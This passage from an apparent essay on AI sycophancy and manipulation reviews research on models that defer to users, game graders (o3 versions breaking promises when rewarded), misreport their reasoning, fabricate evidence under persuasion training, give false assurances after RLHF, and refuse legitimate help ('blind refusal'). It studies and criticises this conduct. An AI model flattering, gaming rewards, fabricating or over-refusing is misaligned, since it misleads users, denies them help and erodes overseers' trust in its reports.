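Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found the same problem when they removed weights instead of adding training. In each of two small models, they set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of several billion, that contributed most to sycophancy. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on general tests. But they also accepted fewer corrections from experts and reference works, including correct ones. The researchers had not used any such corrections to choose the weights. When they chose weights again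 using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same.

In these models, some of the same parts make both a user's guess and an expert's correction persuasive. This counts against the hopeful idea that the models have a complete ability to tell good objections from bad ones and that sycophancy keeps them from using it.

### Lazar on recognising reasons and acting on them

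The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, calls the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons "normative competence". He divides it into analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons and so know which actions they support, and practical competence, the disposition to do what one's reasons support.

This is close to the distinction between receptivity and reactivity, but a person can have either of Lazar's two abilities without the other. Someone may know the right thing to do but be disinclined to do it, while someone else may be terrible at understanding reasons but still be intuitively disposed to act well. Reactivity, by contrast, is an ability to act on reasons one has recognised, so it cannot exist without receptivity.

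Lazar thinks the best current models have considerable analytical competence. When models wrote analyses of moral dilemmas, the strongest met only 60 to 70 percent of philosophers' criteria for a good analysis. When Lazar's group instead asked models to draw up such criteria themselves, the best score rose to 89 percent. As with the false exam statements, models did considerably better when the request changed.

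Practical competence is harder to demonstrate. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) had a model write 1,290 requests for help in getting round a rule. In one, the user was a journalist working under authoritarian censorship. Most requests included a good reason not to follow the rule, because it was unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, was unfairly applied or allowed a justified exception. In the rest, the rule was fair. The researchers sent the requests to 18 configurations of models from seven families, and another model judged the replies.

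Models failed to help with 75.4 percent of the requests that had a good reason for not following a rule. Some of these replies were flat refusals, and others offered sympathy or general information. In 56.5 percent of the unhelpful replies, the model had nonetheless examined that reason.

Based on the published percentages, models helped in about 26 percent of the replies where they discussed whether the rule deserved obedience, and in about 23 percent of the replies where they did not. Discussing the question made almost no difference to whether the user got any help.

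However, the share of refusals in which models recognised an injustice and refused anyway must be lower than 56.5 percent, though nobody knows by how much. A reply counted as examining the reason even if it concluded that the rule should stand, and human reviewers found that the judging model credited replies with this kind of reasoning too readily.

The models were also somewhat sensitive to the quality of the rules. They helped with 24.6 percent of the requests with a good reason behind them and 4.2 percent of those without one. Grok 4 helped far more often than the others. It helped with 58 percent of the justified requests, but it also helped people evade a third of the fair rules.

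Some refusals may have had a separate justification, because more than half of the requests called for information that others could use to do harm. Models still refused 59.6 percent of the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 helped about 10 percent of the time whether or not it reasoned at length before replying, so its refusals were not due to a lack of reflection. Lazar attributes blind refusal to post-training rather than to any limit on what models can do, and suspects that OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour are partly responsible.

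If he is right, the model resembles a clerk who can see that a regulation is unfair but enforces it because the employer insists. We might call the clerk timid or too obedient, but it would be odd to call the clerk careless.

### Whether stated reasons are the reasons that moved the model

*Blind Refusal* uses what models wrote as evidence of their analytical competence, but a model can write about a reason that could not have affected what it did.

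Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 models six moral dilemmas and graded the answers on Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development. Its lowest stages appeal to punishment and self-interest, and its highest to abstract principles such as universal rights. The two highest stages accounted for 86 percent of the models' answers, compared with roughly 20 percent of people's. In most models the stated reasoning broadly matched the chosen action. But a few, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave high-stage justifications for actions that the researchers associated with lower stages, a mismatch they call "moral decoupling".

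This is rather weak evidence that the stated principles had no effect on the choices. Kohlberg graded people's reasons rather than their choices, because people at almost any stage of moral development can defend either choice. A perfect match between principles and choices would not prove much either, since a model could choose first and then produce a principle that fits.

A better method is to plant a cause for the model's answer and see whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that models' step-by-step explanations could systematically misrepresent the causes of their answers. Yanda Chen and colleagues later found similar failures in models trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1.

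So asking the chatbot why it abandoned its answer of 408 won't tell us the reason. It might reply that it had forgotten to carry a digit, which would plausibly explain a wrong sum, but 408 was correct.

### Models that respond to approval

If a model agrees with users to please them, it should agree less when they will never see its answer. Shapira and colleagues told four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader checking facts would. In both cases they said the score depended only on accuracy. A user's mistaken belief shifted the answers by about the same amount either way. The models also followed a false claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it was the user's own belief.

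Shapira and colleagues conclude that this kind of sycophancy comes mostly from giving a user's word too much weight as evidence. If so, the models overestimate how strong a reason is, which is a fault of receptivity. But the source of a claim also mattered somewhat, since models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

The experiment also doesn't rule out that approval instilled a habit of deferring during post-training that now operates no matter who is watching. That habit could still have the function of pleasing people, even if the model doesn't represent anyone as pleased.

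*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for models that represent approval and act on it. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents the process that scores its output (its grader) and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A model that only has habits that earn high scores is not reward-seeking in this sense.

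Such a model is hard to detect because it behaves perfectly whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other learned that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred finishing the task. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

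The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The promise and the task were the same throughout, so the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed would score well, and further training had made it more dependent.

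The o3 versions often made the choice explicit in their written reasoning, but not always. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, they reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and acted to satisfy it in 39 to 42 percent, so in at least 7 percent of transcripts they acted to satisfy the grader without mentioning it.

### Careless about truth or aimed elsewhere

A system like this can be careless about truth even if it is carefully pursuing some other aim. A taxi driver who runs a red light to please a passenger is attentive to the passenger but careless about pedestrians. His aim doesn't excuse him, because the pedestrians' safety bears on what he is doing, whatever he hopes to achieve. An actor who speaks false lines is not careless about truth, because nobody relies on the lines being true. But someone who asks a chatbot for 17 times 24 does rely on the answer, so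 the arithmetic bears on its reply even if the chatbot is aiming to please.

A more serious doubt is that "careless" may be too mild. In one transcript from the o3 run, the user asked for an odd number, but the model noticed that the grader rewarded even ones and deliberately ignored the request. If a model registers that the user is wrong and agrees anyway to win approval, its behavior is closer to what Rudy-Hiller calls recklessness, or to lying. The comparison with a forgetful driver fits better if the user's opinion diverts the model before it has looked up the answer, as Chen and colleagues' results suggest.

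A system that reliably tracks approval would usually need to track truth as well, because competent graders reward correct answers. It would give the correct answer, 408, to a mathematics teacher, but 418 to a parent who had reached that figure by mistake. Its success with the teacher would show that it had the capacity to answer correctly, so on the capacity reading it could be at fault with the parent. Tests with teachers alone would not reveal this fault, so an evaluator would also have to pose questions on which the model predicts approval for the wrong answer.

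## The difference between tracking reasons and showing them to others

Most of the experiments described so far give a model an argument and record what it does next. Klenk's charge of carelessness depends instead on whether a system says things because they show other people their reasons. A model could do very well in the experiments and still be careless in this sense, or do badly without being careless.

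Conrad, an imaginary investment adviser, sells shares in small companies on commission. He reads accounts well, keeps his own savings in a fund that holds thousands of companies, and can tell at once whether an objection to one of his shares is sound. His discrimination gap would be close to 100 points. He uses this skill to guess which sound objections a customer is about to raise, so that he can change the subject first.

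Ruth, a retired teacher, gives her niece free advice about shares. She believes a share that has risen for five years will probably keep rising, and no argument has ever changed her mind. But she tells her niece everything she thinks might matter, including that the company borrowed heavily last year, and asks her to decide for herself. The niece sees that the borrowing matters far more than Ruth thinks.

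Conrad tracks reasons but doesn't show them to others. Ruth tracks them badly but tries to show them, and she partly succeeds because a person can pass on a fact without knowing how strong a reason it is. On Klenk's account, only Conrad manipulates anyone.

Kindness doesn't determine whether someone is manipulating others, as the mother with the biscuit showed. Klenk thinks a school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to pick it up is arguably manipulating them, whereas a marketer can put up a poster listing the real benefits of a medicine without manipulating its readers, even if he doesn't care about them.

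### Whether showing reasons requires tracking them

Engineers install a brake warning light to show drivers a reason to stop, but the light cannot weigh reasons. On the function reading, then, a device can reveal reasons without any capacity to respond to them. But the engineers chose that reason in advance. A chatbot answers questions nobody anticipated, so something in it has to pick out, from everything true about a company, the few facts that bear on the user's decision. That takes some receptivity to reasons, though Ruth's example suggests it need not be very good.

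Receptivity is not enough, partly because the listener also has to recognise the reason. Klenk imagines Kelly, who has good evidence that Bart should vote for Biden. Bart cannot take in that evidence because of his other beliefs, such as whom he trusts, so Kelly appeals to his fondness for donkeys, the symbol of Biden's party. Klenk is unsure whether this is manipulation, but Klenk's conditions imply that it is, since Kelly chose a method that showed Bart no real reason. A model would be in Kelly's position if its best argument were a proof its user could not understand. The better the model was at tracking reasons, the more often this would happen.

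Conrad's case is different, because his customers would understand his reasons but he has no inclination to share them. One could object that he doesn't really track reasons, since a customer's need to know about a risk is itself a reason to mention it, and he ignores it. I think this is right. Someone who responded to every reason, including reasons about how to treat other people, would usually show others their own reasons. But the experiments on sums, proofs and debates test other kinds of reasons. A model may judge arguments about shares very well even if a user's need to hear them doesn't affect what it writes.

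### A question about savings

Suppose Nadia tells a chatbot that she wants to put all her savings, £20,000, into shares in one battery company, and that she has never felt so sure of anything. The best argument against this is that she would be taking a risk that nobody pays her to take. Say every share has the same expected return and typically swings by 40 percent a year, and any two shares have a correlation of 0.25. If she splits her money equally between n shares, its typical swing is

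40% × √(1/n + 0.25 × (1 − 1/n))

This is 40 percent for one share and about 20 percent for a hundred. She could halve her risk without giving up any expected return.

The model can explain all this to anyone who asks for the case against the plan. But praise is the reply Nadia is most likely to enjoy, and the chatbot tells her that her conviction is inspiring and that great investors back their judgment.

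On the capacity reading, the chatbot was careless if it could have told Nadia about the risk in that conversation and did not. Its ability to state the argument on request is only part of the evidence, because a request for objections prompts it to look for them. It must also have been able to raise the argument unasked, for the reason that Nadia would want to know it.

The absence reading requires only that her reasons made no difference to the reply. We could check this by changing her plan to investing in a fund that holds the whole market. If the chatbot calls that plan equally inspiring, it was careless about the first one.

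On the function reading, the praise Nadia receives is indifferent to her reasons if training kept it because users like praise. A warning can also count as indifferent to her reasons. If the developer rewarded warnings only to avoid lawsuits, their function is to protect the developer, and Nadia learns about the risk as a side effect.

### Comparing the reply with one meant to reveal reasons

In a 2024 article on generative AI, Klenk proposes detecting indifference by comparing a system's actual output with what it would have produced for that user, in that situation, if its aim had been to reveal reasons. A discrepancy would be a sign of indifference. Klenk leaves the details open, but an evaluator could start by sending Nadia's message to the model in four versions, about 50 times each, since replies vary from run to run. The scores below are invented.

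| Version | Instruction added to Nadia's message | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 35 |
| Control | Answer carefully and in plain English | 40 |
| Revealing | Choose your reply so that she can see the strongest considerations on each side and judge for herself | 80 |
| Pleasing | Choose the reply that she will rate most highly | 30 |

None of the instructions mentions risk or shares, so the model has to supply the argument itself. Independent financial advisers would first list the considerations that bear on the plan and weight each one. Readers who don't know which instruction the model received would then mark the considerations that each reply makes clear. A reply's score is the combined weight of those considerations as a percentage of the total.

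Here the discrepancy is 45 points (80 − 35). About 5 of those points come from adding any instruction at all, as the control shows. The ordinary reply is much closer to the pleasing one than to the revealing one.

A reply can mention a risk without readers taking it in, so the evaluator should also show the replies to people who have to decide about the plan. Some would consider Nadia's plan, and others would consider a sensible one, such as putting money they won't need for twenty years into a broad fund. The measure is the percentage who drop Nadia's plan minus the percentage who drop the sensible one. This is the discrimination gap measured in the reader instead of the model. A chatbot that frightened everybody away from every investment would score zero.

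A large discrepancy would support the capacity reading by showing that the model can produce a more revealing reply than it normally does, but it would not show why the model normally doesn't. The model may keep ordinary replies short, or treat Nadia's message as a request for encouragement. The discrepancy also would not show that the model aims to reveal reasons, since a model that only tries to satisfy whoever is instructing it would also follow an instruction to reveal them.

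A small discrepancy is even harder to interpret. A model like Ruth might score 30 in both versions because it can do no better, while one like Klenk's vote-seeking politician might score 80 in both because its users happen to like candour. To detect the second kind of model, the evaluator could keep Nadia's plan the same and change only what wins approval, for example by adding that she gives low ratings to anyone who doubts her. If the warning then disappears from the ordinary reply, the model had included it to win approval.

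### Post-training for user satisfaction

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, ran an experiment that resembles part of this test. A shopping assistant had information about the features of three products, while the customer saw only their prices and asked for a particular feature. The researchers varied whether they told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature, that it lacked the feature, or nothing either way. They compared two small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

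Before this training, Llama 3 8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature in 87.5 percent of cases where it did and 11.8 percent of cases where it did not. After the training, these rates were 97.8 and 67.9 percent. The gap between the two rates, which measures how much the claim depended on the fact, fell from about 76 points to 30. The d′ calculated from the same rates also fell, from 2.3 to 1.5, so a greater tendency to say yes does not fully explain the change. When the model had no information, its rate of false assurances rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent.

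Liang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether the product had the feature, and took the probability of a yes as the model's belief, p. They then compared p with what the model had told the customer, y, which is 1 for a claim that the feature is present and 0 for a claim that it is absent:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

An honest speaker and a consistent liar both score near 0 on the index, because their beliefs determine what they say. A speaker whose beliefs make no difference to what they say scores near 1. Training raised the index by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the models had become uncommitted to reporting the truth rather than confused about it. This is close to Conrad's condition, although the probability of a one-word answer is a rough measure of belief.

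The index doesn't measure whether a speaker reveals reasons, since a speaker can mislead with true statements. In one example, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. The untrained model recommended the cheaper of the two vacuums with that filter. The trained model recommended a third, whose filter type was unknown, as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement". It added that the machine had a cord, so there was no battery to worry about. On the researchers' measure of how good the customer's decision was, a misleading reply of this kind was associated with a loss of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after. These figures depend on a language model's judgment of which replies were misleading, and people who made the same judgment barely agreed with one another.

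Another example is close to Nadia's. The researchers told GPT-4o mini to pitch a risky fund with opaque strategies, and a user said they assumed the risks weren't a concern. The model replied that every investment carries some risk, and presented the lack of transparency as a source of flexibility. An adviser checking this reply would have to mark that it mentions risk, which is a good reason to also test what readers decide.

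Training on human rankings can make a model more truthful, as Ouyang and colleagues found. *The Polite Liar* (2025) therefore goes too far in arguing that human feedback rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone regardless of truth, and so builds in indifference to truth. But the customers in the shopping experiment could not see the features, so they could not penalize a false claim.

### Training and prompting for persuasion

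Other researchers have had models openly try to influence people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models tried to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in Britain. The researchers then used another model to check 466,769 of the claims these models made.

Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence persuaded people more than asking it to tell stories or appeal to their values. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. This result is less encouraging for anyone who wants models to reveal reasons, because the same instruction lowered the share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent for one version of GPT-4o, and from 70 to 56 percent for GPT-4.5 in one of the studies.

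One of the training methods comes close to implementing Klenk's manipulator. At each turn, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. For the open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2. The loss of accuracy matters, but so does its small size, which means that a system can choose every message for its effect and still say mostly true things.

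The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the experiments, conditions with more false claims were not more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The errors look like a by-product of saying more, which fits indifference better than deceit. But the researchers had told these models to persuade, so the results show how that aim affects accuracy and don't show that an ordinary chatbot has it.

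A follow-up paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found that models also beat champion debaters, apparently by making many more claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for only 75 percent. Listeners could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of false claims correlated at just 0.05 with listeners' sense that the other party had lied or made things up, and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. An evaluator therefore can't learn from a chatbot's users whether it revealed reasons.

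The best evidence that the reasons a model tracks can differ from the reasons it shows others is from Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained two small models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, with another model as the juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, and its reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror moved towards conviction. When the juror started out doubtful, the number of invented pieces of evidence rose from about one per trial to more than six.

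Some of these inventions were apparently sincere. When the researchers asked the models whether an invented item was true, the models sometimes said yes, more often after the training and more often in the middle of a trial. So training for persuasion made the models worse at tracking the evidence as well as at using it.

Wei and colleagues then tried to fix each problem separately. Extra training made the models almost perfect at recognising invented evidence, but they used about as many fabrications, threats and other misleading or coercive tactics as before. Penalising the tactics cut their number by more than half, but did not significantly improve the models' ability to recognise inventions. The extra training produced something like Conrad, but the penalties did not quite produce Ruth, because a model can avoid penalised tactics without trying to show the juror anything, and because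 the penalties worked better against coercion than against distortion. The same model served as juror and as judge of the tactics, so the experiment would be worth repeating with people.

Training for persuasion doesn't always make a model less accurate. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) compared debating strategies selected for winning with strategies selected for reaching the correct answer. On new questions, the strategies selected for winning were often as accurate or more accurate. This is probably because a debater's opponent will point out bad arguments, so the arguments that win are often good ones. Nadia's conversation has no opponent to point out what the praise leaves out, and she can rate the reply years before she learns what the shares were worth.
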